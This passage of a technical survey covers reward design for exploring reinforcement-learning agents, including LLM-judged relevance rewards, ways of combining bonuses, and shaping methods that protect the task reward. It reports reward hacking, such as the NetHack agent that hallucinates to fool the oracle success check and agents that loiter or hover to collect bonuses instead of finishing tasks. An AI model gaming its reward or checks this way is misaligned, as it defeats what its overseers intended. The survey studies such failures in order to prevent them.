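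r = r̂(message) / N(message)^β

if the learned score r̂ exceeded a threshold, and 0 otherwise. N counts how often the message has already appeared in the episode, and β here sets how quickly repetition reduces the reward. An agent trained on this reward alone achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself.

Changing the judge's instructions was also a convenient way to steer the agent. When Klissarov and colleagues told the language model to prefer agents that maximise their gold, the resulting agent collected 106% more gold than one trained with the unmodified instructions. A preference for combat raised the number of monsters killed by 150%, but a preference for going deeper raised the number of descents by only 17%.

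Motif needs an environment that describes itself in words, which a kitchen doesn't do. Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, replaced the messages with images and the language model with GPT-4, which can compare pictures. Their method works as follows:

1. An agent explores with Plan2Explore, an existing method that rewards ensemble disagreement, and stores the images it sees.
2. GPT-4 compares pairs of these images and says which is more interesting.
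3. A network learns an interestingness reward from the answers, with the same kind of loss as in HaSD.
4. A new agent explores. It learns a world model, a network that predicts what will follow its actions, and this model also learns to predict the interestingness reward.
5. The agent trains its exploration policy inside the world model, on a combination of predicted interestingness and ensemble disagreement.

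For a simulated robot arm at a desk, the researchers had GPT-4 judge 200,000 pairs from two camera angles and kept only the 70% on which its two answers agreed. At their stated prices, these judgements cost about $1,200. This main robot experiment involved some human engineering, because the researchers had first selected the pairs with a hand-written test of interestingness to ensure contrasts between interesting and dull images. They expect that a larger random sample would make this test unnecessary.

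The researchers instructed GPT-4 to count holding or pushing an object as interesting, but not stretching the arm in empty air. In another version, GPT-4 first described the scene and proposed worthwhile behaviour itself, which led to about as many interactions with objects. This suggests that GPT-4's idea of what was interesting at the desk was close to the researchers', but whether such judgements match those of other people needs checking separately.

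### The switching rule

A constant weight on uncertainty would apply equally in front of a blank wall and in front of a locked door. Sancaktar and colleagues let it depend on the situation instead:

r = a_go · r_interest + b_go · r_uncertainty, if r_interest < Q

r = a_explore · r_interest + b_explore · r_uncertainty, if r_interest ≥ Q

The threshold Q is a quantile of the agent's recent predictions of interestingness, for example the level that only a tenth of states exceed. Below Q, interestingness has more weight, so the agent moves toward more interesting states. Above Q, uncertainty has more weight, so the agent explores. In one game, the weights for interestingness and uncertainty were 1 and 0.05 below Q, and 0.25 and 1 above it. Because Q is based on recent predictions, it rises as the agent finds more interesting states.

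SENSEI and Plan2Explore were compared on two tasks in MiniHack, a toolkit for building small dungeons in the style of NetHack. In KeyRoom, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and find the staircase behind it. In KeyChest, it has to find a key in one room and use it to open a chest in another. The agents explored for 500,000 steps without access to the task reward. Across ten runs, SENSEI picked up keys, unlocked doors, stood at the chest holding the key and completed both tasks more often than Plan2Explore.

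After exploration, an agent that started with SENSEI's world model learned each task faster than one that started with Plan2Explore's model or from scratch. In KeyRoom, PPO, a common learning method that uses no world model, needed more than 20 million steps to solve the task consistently. SENSEI's total should include the earlier Plan2Explore run that supplied images for GPT-4, which added only 500,000 steps.

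At the robot desk, which has buttons, blocks, a ball, a drawer and a sliding cabinet, SENSEI interacted more with most of the objects than Plan2Explore or Random Network Distillation (RND) did, on average over three runs of a million steps. RND rewards an agent for images on which it can't yet predict the output of a fixed random network. Plan2Explore mostly stretched the arm, and RND mostly moved it around the middle of the desk, where it hit the buttons.

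There were only three runs, and success at named tasks can be misleading. Plan2Explore often opened the cabinet, for example, because an outstretched arm happens to push it all the way. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's judgements with their hand-written test, the agent interacted with objects even more, so GPT-4's errors had been reducing those interactions.

### Hovering by the chest

Sancaktar and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty reward was necessary by removing it and rewarding the agent only for interestingness. In KeyRoom, this agent often picked up the key but then explored too little to find and open the door. In KeyChest, it often brought the key to the chest and stayed there, because GPT-4's comparisons had led to a high reward for that state and opening the chest would have ended the episode. It completed the task far less often than the agent with both rewards.

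A calculation with invented rewards shows how strong this incentive is. Suppose that standing at the chest with the key earns 0.8 per step, and the moment of opening earns 1. An episode lasts up to 800 steps, and the agent arrives with 500 left. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting until time runs out is worth

0.8 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 79.5

while opening the chest is worth 1. The hovering agent is maximising its reward correctly. Even if GPT-4 rated an open chest ten times as highly, waiting would still be worth about eight times as much.

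The uncertainty reward weakens this incentive but doesn't necessarily remove it. With the KeyChest weights, once the agent can predict everything above the threshold, each step of waiting there gives a reward of 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, for a total of about 19.9 over the whole wait. Opening the chest would need an uncertainty reward of more than 19 to compete. SENSEI rescales its rewards, so the real figures will differ. The uncertainty reward encourages the agent to try actions whose effects it can't yet predict, such as opening the chest. By the time the outcome is predictable and waiting is attractive again, the world model has already learned what opening the chest does. This may be enough for exploration, but it would be a poor way to train the final behaviour.

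The agent's choice to wait also depends on where the scores' zero point lies, which the comparisons don't determine. If the network had subtracted 1 from all its scores, it would have predicted GPT-4's choices equally well. Each step by the chest would then earn −0.2, the wait would be worth about −20, and opening the chest would be worth 0, so the agent would open it immediately. But it would also have a reason to end the episode in any other way it could, such as getting killed. A kitchen robot with such a reward might learn to switch itself off. When an agent can end the episode, someone has to decide what ending it is worth, because comparisons of images don't provide that value.

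### Sum, switch or product

Another rule multiplies the rewards, so that relevance scales the exploration reward. The table compares the three rules in four kitchen situations, again with invented values. The sum gives both rewards a weight of 1, and the switching rule uses the KeyChest weights with a threshold of 0.5.

| Situation | Relevance | Novelty | Sum | Switch | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
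| Watching television static | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Holding a plate over the rack for the hundredth time | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Pulling the dishwasher door for the first time | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.40 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Gripping a fork by its edge for the first time | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

All three rules favour the dishwasher door. The fork, a possible stepping stone to gripping plates, is the harder case. In a fixed sum, no weight on novelty gives the fork a higher reward than both the static and the idle plate, because the weight would have to be above 1 to beat the plate and below 0.5 to beat the static. The agent can earn reward from relevance or novelty alone, so it can fail by staying idle with a relevant object or by seeking novelty unrelated to the goal.

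Sancaktar and colleagues found a similar sensitivity at the robot desk. They tried six pairs of fixed weights, and none beat the switching rule or consistently matched it. With a high weight on interestingness, the arm mostly stuck to the drawer, the buttons and one block. Under each of four settings of the switching rule, the agent did at least about as well as Plan2Explore, and its behaviour never narrowed in this way. A fixed sum did work in HaSD, but there the exploration reward kept encouraging movement and the preference itself favoured distance.

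Under the switching rule, an agent could do best by stopping just short of an interesting place, because the reward can drop when relevance crosses the threshold. Once the novelty of the dishwasher door has faded to 0.1, being there earns 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.25, while a state with relevance 0.49, just below the threshold, earns about 0.5. The rule also gives little reward for anything the judge scores as low in relevance, so in the table the fork earns less than holding a plate. The rule suits cases where the judge is good at recognising promising places but can't identify what to do there.

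Multiplying the relevance and exploration rewards, instead of adding them, makes hovering worthless because relevance without exploration earns nothing. It can also make the static less attractive without doing the same to the dishwasher door, which lowering the weight on curiosity cannot do. *Do's and Don'ts* (2024) multiplied a skill reward by the output of a network trained on instruction videos. Motif's reward, which divides a relevance score by a count, is also a product of relevance and novelty.

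Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, tested a particularly simple version:

r = f(s′) · r_skill

Here f is 1 if a state is desirable and a lower number c if it is not. For camera images, the researchers use CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to determine which of two sentences, such as "stands normally" and "flips over", fits better. METRA, a successor to LSD, supplies the skill reward. A simulated two-legged runner trained with METRA alone flipped over in more than 70% of episodes. Of all the methods tested, the product with c = 0 led to the least flipping, and the runner covered about as much ground. An agent trained on relevance scores alone learned only static postures.

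Setting c to 0 can suppress too much exploration. On a four-legged robot, Yang and colleagues found that it reduced flips to under 20% but left the robot near its starting point almost all the time. With c = 0.1, the robot stopped flipping altogether and explored much more. An untrained robot falls often, so if fallen states earn no reward, most of its early exploration goes unrewarded. The problem got worse when a state had to satisfy several conditions at once to count as desirable. The agent might then satisfy one and ignore the rest, or learn not to move at all. A small positive weight for undesirable states helps protect against this and keeps some reward for stepping stones like the fork.

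*COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent product method that uses graded weights and very little feedback. A judge labels short segments as bad, neutral or good. Any other state s gets a weight w(s) between 0 and 2, which depends on its distance to the nearest labelled state of each kind. The method measures this distance in the space the agent learns for its skills, where states are close together if the agent can get quickly from one to the other. In most of the tests, 40 labelled segments of 20 steps each were enough. The agent needs no separate reward network, which might overfit to so few labels.

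In these tests, a simulated ant had to stay in the north, stay within a range, or avoid holes. Its score was the number of safe squares of floor it visited minus the number of unsafe ones, averaged over five runs. "Adapted *Do's and Don'ts*" is a version of *Do's and Don'ts* that learned from the same kind of online feedback instead of expert videos.

| Method | Stay north | Stay in range | Avoid holes |
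|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| LSD | −1,057 | −917 | 933 |
| METRA | −1,426 | −1,247 | 1,179 |
| Adapted *Do's and Don'ts* | 1,307 | −428 | 1,132 |
| COLLIE | 1,333 | 362 | 1,149 |
| COLLIE with ideal weights | 1,381 | 621 | 1,296 |

Steering helped most where much of the reachable space was off limits. In the task with holes, METRA, which had no guidance, scored slightly higher than COLLIE because most of the floor was safe. A program that knew the rules supplied COLLIE's labels. With only 10 labels, COLLIE's score for staying north fell to 801 and varied widely between runs.

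Luan and colleagues also start with pure exploration and bring in the weights gradually, because early labels would otherwise cause abrupt changes in the reward. HaSD and SRSD begin without steering as well. Although their formulas differ, all three methods explore freely until there is something to judge, and then steer. This schedule is probably the safest choice for a new method.

Multiplying the exploration reward by a relevance weight doesn't prohibit the agent from entering forbidden areas. With a weight of 0, the agent earns nothing in a forbidden area but loses nothing either, so it may well cut through one to reach a good area on the other side. A relevance reward that is added instead can at least be negative, which penalizes the agent for entering.

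A strict product is more attractive when the judge can be exact. *ExTra* (2026) rewards a language model for giving an answer unlike its earlier ones, but only if the answer is correct. This works well when the model already gives correct answers occasionally, but if it never does, the novelty reward is always zero and can't help it find the first one.

### When a task reward joins in

All these agents explored, or could have explored, before anyone gave them a task. Users will often want to add the task reward to the sum, and Klissarov and colleagues found that this can produce behaviour that neither reward produces alone. In one NetHack task, the agent earns 50 points for finding the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. With Motif's reward and the task reward together, the agent succeeded in about 30% of attempts. No earlier method had made real progress on this task without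 human demonstrations.

But the agent almost never left the first level. It had learned to survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mould, then kill it and eat the corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then stayed close to another monster without attacking until the monster looked like the oracle. The program that checks for success accepted this. An agent trained on the task reward alone never found the trick because it lacked the skills to survive that long. Motif's reward had taught the first agent those skills, and adding the task reward led the agent to use them to cheat.

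The researchers call this "misalignment by composition". When they reworded the language model's instructions but kept largely the same meaning, the agent went down into the dungeon and looked for the real oracle. So whoever steers the agent has to check its behavior under the combined reward as well as each reward separately. None of the rules for combining relevance and exploration guarantees that the best policy for the task stays the best once the other rewards are added.

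## Keeping exploration bonuses from overriding the task

When a user sets a task, any reward added to the task reward can give the agent a reason to put the task off. This applies to relevance rewards as much as to curiosity rewards. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep these bonuses while ensuring that the best policy for the combined reward is still the best policy for the task.

### When loitering pays more than the task

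Suppose the kitchen robot earns a reward of 1 for clearing the dishes. An episode ends when the robot succeeds or after 20 steps, and rewards are not discounted. If it has three new experiences on the way to the dishwasher, each worth a bonus of 0.1, it earns 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. If it rearranges the cutlery for all 20 steps instead, and every arrangement is new, it earns 20 × 0.1 = 2, so a robot that maximises its total reward will leave the dishes on the table.

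Any bonus below about 0.059 would make the dishes the better choice. But that threshold depends on the length of the episode and the distractions available, and the user rarely knows either. With 40 steps instead of 20, the bonus would have to be below 0.027.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, worked out when stalling pays in DoorKey, a small grid world. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which earns a task reward of 1. It also earns c/n for its nth visit to a position within an episode. Next to the goal, stalling for t steps on a tile it has already visited n times is worthwhile if

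1 − γᵗ < c/(n + 1) + γc/(n + 2) + … + γᵗ⁻¹c/(n + t)

The left side is the task reward lost through the delay, and the right side is the bonus gained. With c = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, each step of delay loses about 0.005 of task reward. A second visit adds a bonus of 0.0125, a third 0.0083 and a fourth 0.0063, so the agent maximizes its total reward by delaying until the fourth visit. The counts reset every episode, so this incentive does not fade with training. After training, an agent with this bonus took 62 steps per episode on average, while the best agents in the same test took about 36.

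### Requiring as much task reward as a task-only policy

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, state the user's wish as a constraint. Their method, EIPO, looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_mixed(π) subject to J_task(π) = max over π′ of J_task(π′)

where J_task is the expected return from the task reward alone and J_mixed also includes the bonus. Loitering earns no task reward, so it violates the constraint however large its bonus is.

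The difficulty is that nobody knows the largest achievable task reward in advance. EIPO therefore trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses it as the benchmark. It also replaces the strict constraint with a price λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, for falling short of that benchmark:

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [ J_mixed(π) + λ(J_task(π) − max over π′ of J_task(π′)) ]

For the mixed policy, this amounts to training on (1 + λ) · r_task + r_intrinsic. In the kitchen, clearing the dishes is then worth 1.3 + λ and loitering is still worth 2, so the dishes win once λ exceeds 0.7. The program finds λ by alternating between the two policies:

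1. The mixed policy acts, and the program trains the task-only policy on the resulting experience.
2. When this stops helping, the task-only policy acts, and the program trains the mixed policy.
3. When that stops helping too, the program estimates how much task reward each policy earns. If the mixed policy earns less, λ rises. If it earns more, λ falls. Then the cycle starts again.

Each policy learns from experience the other gathered. This works only while the two behave similarly, so training limits how much they can differ.

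The benchmark is only as good as the task-only policy trained so far. Before either policy has found the dishwasher, both earn no task reward, so any behaviour satisfies the constraint and the robot can explore freely. But if the task-only policy converges on a mediocre solution, the mixed policy only has to match it.

Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games with Random Network Distillation (RND) as the bonus. EIPO had an estimated 0.65 probability of outscoring training on the task reward alone. The probability for RND with a fixed weight was 0.49, so the bonus hurt about as often as it helped. EIPO also had a 0.59 probability of beating a version of RND whose weight shrank on a fixed schedule. In most games λ rose over time, as expected if exploration matters most at the start. In some it fell, and in Carnival the score jumped late in training as the bonus regained influence,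 which a steadily shrinking weight would have prevented.

EIPO made these gains without doing worse in games that need a lot of exploration. In the games where RND had beaten task-only training, EIPO's average score was slightly higher than RND's, though the confidence intervals overlapped widely. The gains were less consistent with a different bonus based on prediction error, so EIPO may still need some tuning for each kind of bonus.

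*CIM* (Zheng, Ma and Wang, 2022) also adjusts the balance with a Lagrange multiplier, and it limits what can earn a bonus. The designer names the few measurements that matter for the task, such as a robot's position, and the agent earns a bonus only for variety in those. For a simulated humanoid, the bonus then covers 2 dimensions instead of 376. In the kitchen, the designer would leave the cutlery out of the bonus, which works if the designer is right that the task won't need it.

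### Paying the bonus and taking it back

EIPO's constraint would protect the task if the program could enforce it exactly, but in practice the program works with estimates. Potential-based shaping offers a proof instead, by changing the form of the bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell established the central theorem in 1999. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add this to the task reward:

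F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A policy is then optimal with the bonus exactly when it is optimal without it, whatever the potentials are. The original theorem covers tasks that never end and tasks that end in one particular state.

The proof adds up the discounted bonuses from the present state sₜ onward:

[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] + γ[γΦ(sₜ₊₂) − Φ(sₜ₊₁)] + … = −Φ(sₜ)

Every later potential is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel. The remaining term depends on the agent's current state, so it lowers the value of every available action by the same amount and can't change which one is best. In an early experiment that Forbes and colleagues recount, an agent that received a bonus for riding a bicycle toward a goal learned to ride in small circles. If the bonus came from a potential that rises toward the goal, riding away would subtract what riding closer had added, apart from discounting,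 and circling would be pointless.

If an episode can end in different states, the potential of the final state doesn't cancel, and the agent could influence it. Grzes fixed this in 2017 by setting the potential to zero at the end of the episode.

Curiosity doesn't fit this scheme directly, because the novelty of a fork arrangement depends on the robot's whole history as well as on its present state. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way around this. Let Uₜ be the discounted sum of all bonuses from step t to the end of the episode. Then

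Fₜ = Uₜ − γUₜ₊₁

so any sequence of bonuses already has the required form, with −Uₜ as the potential, and only the ending needs correcting. Their method, PBIM, pays the bonuses as usual until the last of the N steps and then charges the agent

F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_N₋₂/γ

Later rewards count for less, so a later deduction has to be larger to cancel an earlier bonus. Dividing by γ makes it larger by the right amount. The kitchen example has no discounting, so the deductions equal the bonuses. Clearing the dishes gives a total reward of 1.3 − 0.3 = 1 and loitering gives 2 − 2 = 0, so the robot clears the dishes.

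A bonus can help even if it is always deducted later, because the agent learns gradually. The bonus arrives immediately and encourages the robot to try the dishwasher door, but the deduction comes much later, and the robot needs a lot of experience to connect the two. By then it may have found the task reward. If it connects them too early, it loses its incentive to explore before it has learned the task.

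Subtracting the accumulated bonuses at the end of each episode can also mislead the agent. The large final penalty makes places reached late look bad and places near the start look good, which is usually unhelpful for exploration. A normalised version of PBIM therefore subtracts the average bonus at each step, so that the bonuses and the amount subtracted at the end both average zero.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* generalises the method by letting the designer choose when to take each bonus back. In Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), a function m(t, i) gives the share of the bonus from step i that the agent repays at step t:

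F′ₜ = Fₜ − Σ γⁱ⁻ᵗ Fᵢ m(t, i), summed over i from 0 to t

The simplest choice is a fixed delay of D steps, cut short if the episode ends first. With D = 0 the bonus disappears immediately, and with a very long delay GRM becomes PBIM.

The proof that bonuses don't change the best policies requires three conditions. Episodes must end. Each bonus must be subtracted from the agent's reward exactly once, and never before the agent receives it. A bonus may depend on what the agent has done so far, but not on what it does later. Visit counts and prediction errors meet the last condition, but most versions of empowerment don't, because they depend on the agent's future actions.

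Forbes and colleagues tested these methods in DoorKey, where an episode lasts at most 640 steps. The small bonus in the table has c = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, so the agent rarely gains by stalling. The large bonus has c = 0.025 and γ = 0.995. Both GRM rows show results without normalisation.

| Method | Small bonus: training steps to converge | Small bonus: steps per episode | Large bonus: training steps to converge | Large bonus: steps per episode |
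|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2.95 million | 35.9 | never | 634.8 |
| Bonus without repayment | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| PBIM, not normalised | 2.29 million | 37.1 | never | 634.7 |
| GRM, delay of 10 | 1.01 million | 37.4 | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| GRM, delay of 1 | 5.39 million | 36.2 | 5.86 million | 35.7 |

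With the large bonus and a delay of 10 steps, the agent found much shorter routes and learned about five times faster than with the unrepaid bonus. Both versions of PBIM have the same guarantee, yet one never learned the task. With a delay of 1 step, the agent ended up with the shortest route but learned slowly, and in a third setting, with c = 0.02, it failed altogether. The theorem doesn't help a designer choose between these delays.

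### Correcting only the harmful bonuses

The same group then tried its methods on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that PBIM never scored a point. An episode there can last 4,500 steps, so with a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty that cancels a bonus from the first step can be about 10¹⁹ times as large as the bonus. Penalties of that size ruined the training, and the agent learned to stand still. GRM did best when it cancelled each bonus after 1 step, but it still scored significantly worse than RND without any cancelling penalties.

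Their new method, ADOPS, is based on the observation that potential-based methods are stricter than they need to be. Those methods make the total bonus the same for every action, but protecting the task only requires that the best action remain the best. If the bonus happened to be an exact copy of the task reward, it would be harmless and very informative. Potential-based methods would still cancel it, while ADOPS in its ideal form would leave it unchanged.

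ADOPS needs separate estimates of future task rewards and future bonuses. V_task and V_bonus are the totals that the agent expects from the present state under its current policy, and Q_task is the task total if it takes a particular action first. The method adds a correction F₂ to the bonus F:

Ω = V_task − Q_task + V_bonus − γV_bonus(s′) − F

F₂ = min(0, Ω − ε) if Q_task < V_task

F₂ = max(0, Ω) if Q_task ≥ V_task

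where ε is a tiny positive number. If an action is worse for the task than the current policy, the first case lowers its bonus just enough to keep it worse overall. If the action is at least as good for the task, the second case raises its bonus where necessary, so that a lack of novelty can't count against it.

In the kitchen example, we can treat the choice between the two routes as a single decision and assume the robot's current policy is to clear the dishes. Then V_task = 1 and V_bonus = 0.3. Loitering has Q_task = 0 and bonuses of 2, so Ω = 1 − 0 + 0.3 − 2 = −0.7. The correction lowers the value of loitering by a little over 0.7, to slightly less than 1.3. Clearing the dishes is still worth 1.3, including its bonuses. Repayment would have removed the bonuses from both routes.

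ADOPS doesn't require episodes to end, and the bonus may depend on future actions. But the proof assumes that training settles only on policies that no change to a single action would clearly improve, and it relies on good estimates of future rewards. Those estimates are poor early in training, so Forbes and colleagues also tested ADOPES, a variant in which the correction starts at zero and reaches full strength at the end.

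Over 20 runs per method, ADOPES scored significantly higher than RND (p = 0.038). Plain ADOPS also had a higher average than RND, and both clearly beat the earlier methods with guarantees. One of those, PIES, steadily reduces the weight of the bonus to zero, which it reached halfway through training in this test. Its agents did well at first, but their scores fell sharply as the bonus approached zero and never recovered.

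This evidence is encouraging but narrow, since it comes from one game with one kind of bonus, and the comparison didn't include EIPO. A version of ADOPES with half the initial bonus learned even faster, so the weight given to the bonus still matters.

### Bonuses that fade as the agent learns

PIES removes the bonus on a schedule, whether or not the agent is ready. A bonus for information gain should instead fade because the agent has less left to learn. If all the bonuses in the kitchen example shrank in the same proportion, clearing the dishes would become the better choice once the bonuses had fallen to 59% of their original size.

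*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that this bonus tends to zero as data accumulates, so the value of every policy approaches its value for the task alone. The proof assumes that the agent's initial beliefs don't rule out the environment's true behaviour and that its observations are informative enough to identify that behaviour. A bonus based on prediction error is not guaranteed to tend to zero.

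The fading can take a very long time. For one common type of statistical model, the proof gives a rate of

n^(−1/(2 + d/a))

where n is the number of observations, d the number of dimensions of the state and action together, and a a measure of how smooth the environment's behaviour is. With d = 2 and a = 1, the rate is n^(−1/4), so shrinking the bonus to a tenth takes 10,000 times as much data. With d = 10 and a = 2, it takes ten million times as much. These rates apply to data gathered at random, and an agent that chooses its observations well may do better. Still, a robot with a camera could spend its whole working life at the cutlery drawer before the bonus became negligible.

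In a noisy version of Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the information-gain bonus fell close to zero, while prediction error levelled off well above it. An agent that planned ahead with the information-gain bonus solved the task within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs. The same agent solved it in only 8 of 20 when its bonus was the total uncertainty of its predictions, including noise. Planning needs much more computation, because the agent has to maintain a model of its own uncertainty and simulate many possible futures. The extra computation makes sense for a real robot, because each attempt takes time and wears out the hardware, but less so in a fast simulator.

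### What the guarantees protect

All of these proofs concern the best policy, which the agent may never find. In Montezuma's Revenge, PBIM's guarantee held, but the agent stood still. Removing the bonus entirely also preserves the best policy, but in the harder DoorKey setting the agent couldn't learn the task without it. In Forbes and colleagues' test on a long, narrow grid beside a cliff, agents with PBIM earned more than those without a bonus, but none of them settled on a reliable route in the time allowed. A user choosing a method should therefore give more weight to how well agents learned with it in similar environments than to whether it has a proof.

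The guarantees don't preserve broad exploration either. Once the robot reliably clears the dishes, a bonus that is later subtracted in full gives it no lasting reason to try the upper rack or practise setting the table. EIPO's constraint allows more exploration because, among policies that earn the maximum task reward, it favours the one with the most bonus. But it still rules out giving up any task reward for a skill that the user might need next month. An owner who wants the robot to be ready for other chores has to set aside time for it to explore without the current task.

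The proof also doesn't cover anything the task reward leaves out. If the reward is 1 for a cleared table, a robot that breaks two glasses while clearing it is still optimal. The NetHack agent that used hallucination to complete the oracle task earned the full task reward, so these methods would not rule out its trick. Without a task reward, every policy is equally good, so the guarantee rules nothing out. SENSEI's agent was exploring without a task reward when it hovered by the chest. If opening the chest had earned a task reward, repayment would have cancelled everything the agent earned by waiting.

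Because the proofs leave so much open, it helps to be able to check what the bonus is doing to a particular agent. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, suggest learning two separate values for each action, Q for the task and U for exploration, and choosing the action with the highest

Q + κU

The user can change κ at any time without retraining, and setting it to 0 switches exploration off. If the kitchen robot clears the dishes with κ at 0 but not at its usual setting, the bonus is overriding the task. If it fails at both settings, it probably hasn't learned the task yet, and reducing the bonus could make matters worse.

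## Steering which goals the agent practises

Most of the methods so far steer an agent by changing its reward, and much of the trouble comes from agents that collect reward without doing anything useful. With an autotelic agent, the user can instead influence which goals it practises and leave the reward for reaching them unchanged. Suppose the kitchen robot can practise "fork in the third compartment", "television on channel 7" or "plate in the rack". Whichever goal it gets, it receives a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. Making the plate goal ten times as likely gives the robot more practice with plates, but it still gets no reward for hovering over the rack without putting a plate in it.

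Mistakes about relevance therefore do a different kind of harm. They make the robot waste practice on useless goals or keep it from practising a useful one. A faulty test of success can still mislead the robot, as with any reward.

### A curriculum from two averages

A curriculum is a rule for choosing what the agent practises next. One popular curriculum favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing, because the rate stays flat both on tasks it has mastered and on tasks it can't do at all. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) applied this curriculum to a Minecraft agent instructed to obtain particular items, and combined it with a bonus for items the agent couldn't yet obtain reliably. The agent learned much more efficiently and performed far better than agents that practised all items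 equally often.

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, extended this curriculum. Their program regularly tests the agent on every task and then takes four steps:

1. It corrects the success rate t for luck, using the rate t_random that random actions achieve: t_norm = (t − t_random) / (1 − t_random).
2. It updates a fast average, p_fast ← 0.1 · t_norm + 0.9 · p_fast, and then a slow one, p_slow ← 0.1 · p_fast + 0.9 · p_slow.
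3. It computes learning progress as LP = |f(p_fast) − f(p_slow)|, where f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p)).
4. It standardises these values across tasks, passes them through an S-shaped curve that keeps each weight between 0 and 1, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. These are the probabilities of practising each task.

The slow average trails the fast one, so the gap between them is large when success has changed recently. Because step 3 takes the absolute difference, a task the agent is forgetting also gets more practice. The function f magnifies changes at low success rates, so a rise from 5% to 10% counts about 28 times as much as a rise from 90% to 95%.

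Suppose the kitchen robot has never managed to rack a plate, then suddenly succeeds half the time and stays at that level. If random actions never succeed, the formulas give these values:

| Tests since the jump | Fast average | Slow average | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.005 |

The robot practises with plates often for a while, and then the curriculum switches to other goals, even though the robot still fails half the time. Before the first success, learning progress is 0, just as it would be for an impossible task.

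Engineers still use this kind of curriculum. *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simpler version for robots learning to walk on difficult ground. It measures progress as the change in average reward between two consecutive evaluations. Every task is a variation on walking, so progress on any of them is probably useful to the user.

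### Learnable but boring

That isn't assured in a kitchen, where the robot can keep making progress on new arrangements of cutlery that nobody needs. Zhang and colleagues give the same example, an agent that rearranges silverware indefinitely.

OMNI adds a language model as the relevance judge. After each round of tests, it sorts the tasks:

1. The program takes the unlabelled task with the highest success rate and labels it interesting.
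2. It gives the language model the list of interesting tasks, presented as things the agent does well, and asks which of the remaining tasks are boring.
3. It repeats these two steps until every task has a label.
4. It multiplies the sampling weight of each boring task by 0.001.

For example, if "collect wood" has the highest success rate, it becomes the first interesting task. The language model then labels collecting two to ten pieces of wood as boring, so the next interesting task might be "place table".

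Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, with GPT-3 as the judge. They chose 15 tasks from the game as interesting and added 90 boring ones that only repeated an action a set number of times, such as "collect 7 wood" or "make 3 stone pickaxes". They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed, to represent tasks far beyond its abilities. Each method ran ten times for 100 million steps. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

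| How the agent chose tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned | Success rate on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 78% |
| Learning progress alone | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| All tasks equally often | 4 | 3 | 10% |

### Why narrower practice taught more

The agent with OMNI hardly practised the boring tasks, yet it learned about 68 of them, while the agent that followed learning progress alone learned about 46. In this test, steering the agent toward relevant goals also broadened its exploration.

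The main reason is probably that the boring tasks were repeats of the interesting ones. An agent that can collect one piece of wood needs to learn little more to collect five. Time spent on the hardest interesting tasks also made more of the repeats possible, because an agent can't make two iron pickaxes until it learns to make one. A kitchen robot that practises "plate in the rack" might similarly learn to rack two plates, but it wouldn't learn to find channel 7. If the tasks the judge rejects have little in common with those it accepts, steering will probably reduce breadth.

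The labels were also easy to get right. GPT-3's instructions included worked examples that marked repeats of a mastered task as boring. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with a program that grouped tasks by how similar their descriptions were, the agent did about as well. The agent also did about as well with OMNI as with a perfect, handmade list of interesting tasks.

They tried several harder variants, with 30 million steps per run. In one, they added combinations such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe", which brought the number of boring tasks to 195. OMNI's agent learned 96 tasks, compared with 67 using learning progress alone and 101 using the handmade list. The similarity program did significantly worse than GPT-3 here because it could treat a long combined task as new even when the agent already knew both parts. OMNI also kept its lead when they restored the monsters and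 hunger they had removed from the game, though they ran that test only three times.

In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks made up of sequences of instructions, the agent learned 8 tasks using OMNI with GPT-4 as the judge, and 4 using learning progress alone. Even 8 tasks are a tiny part of what the user might ask for.

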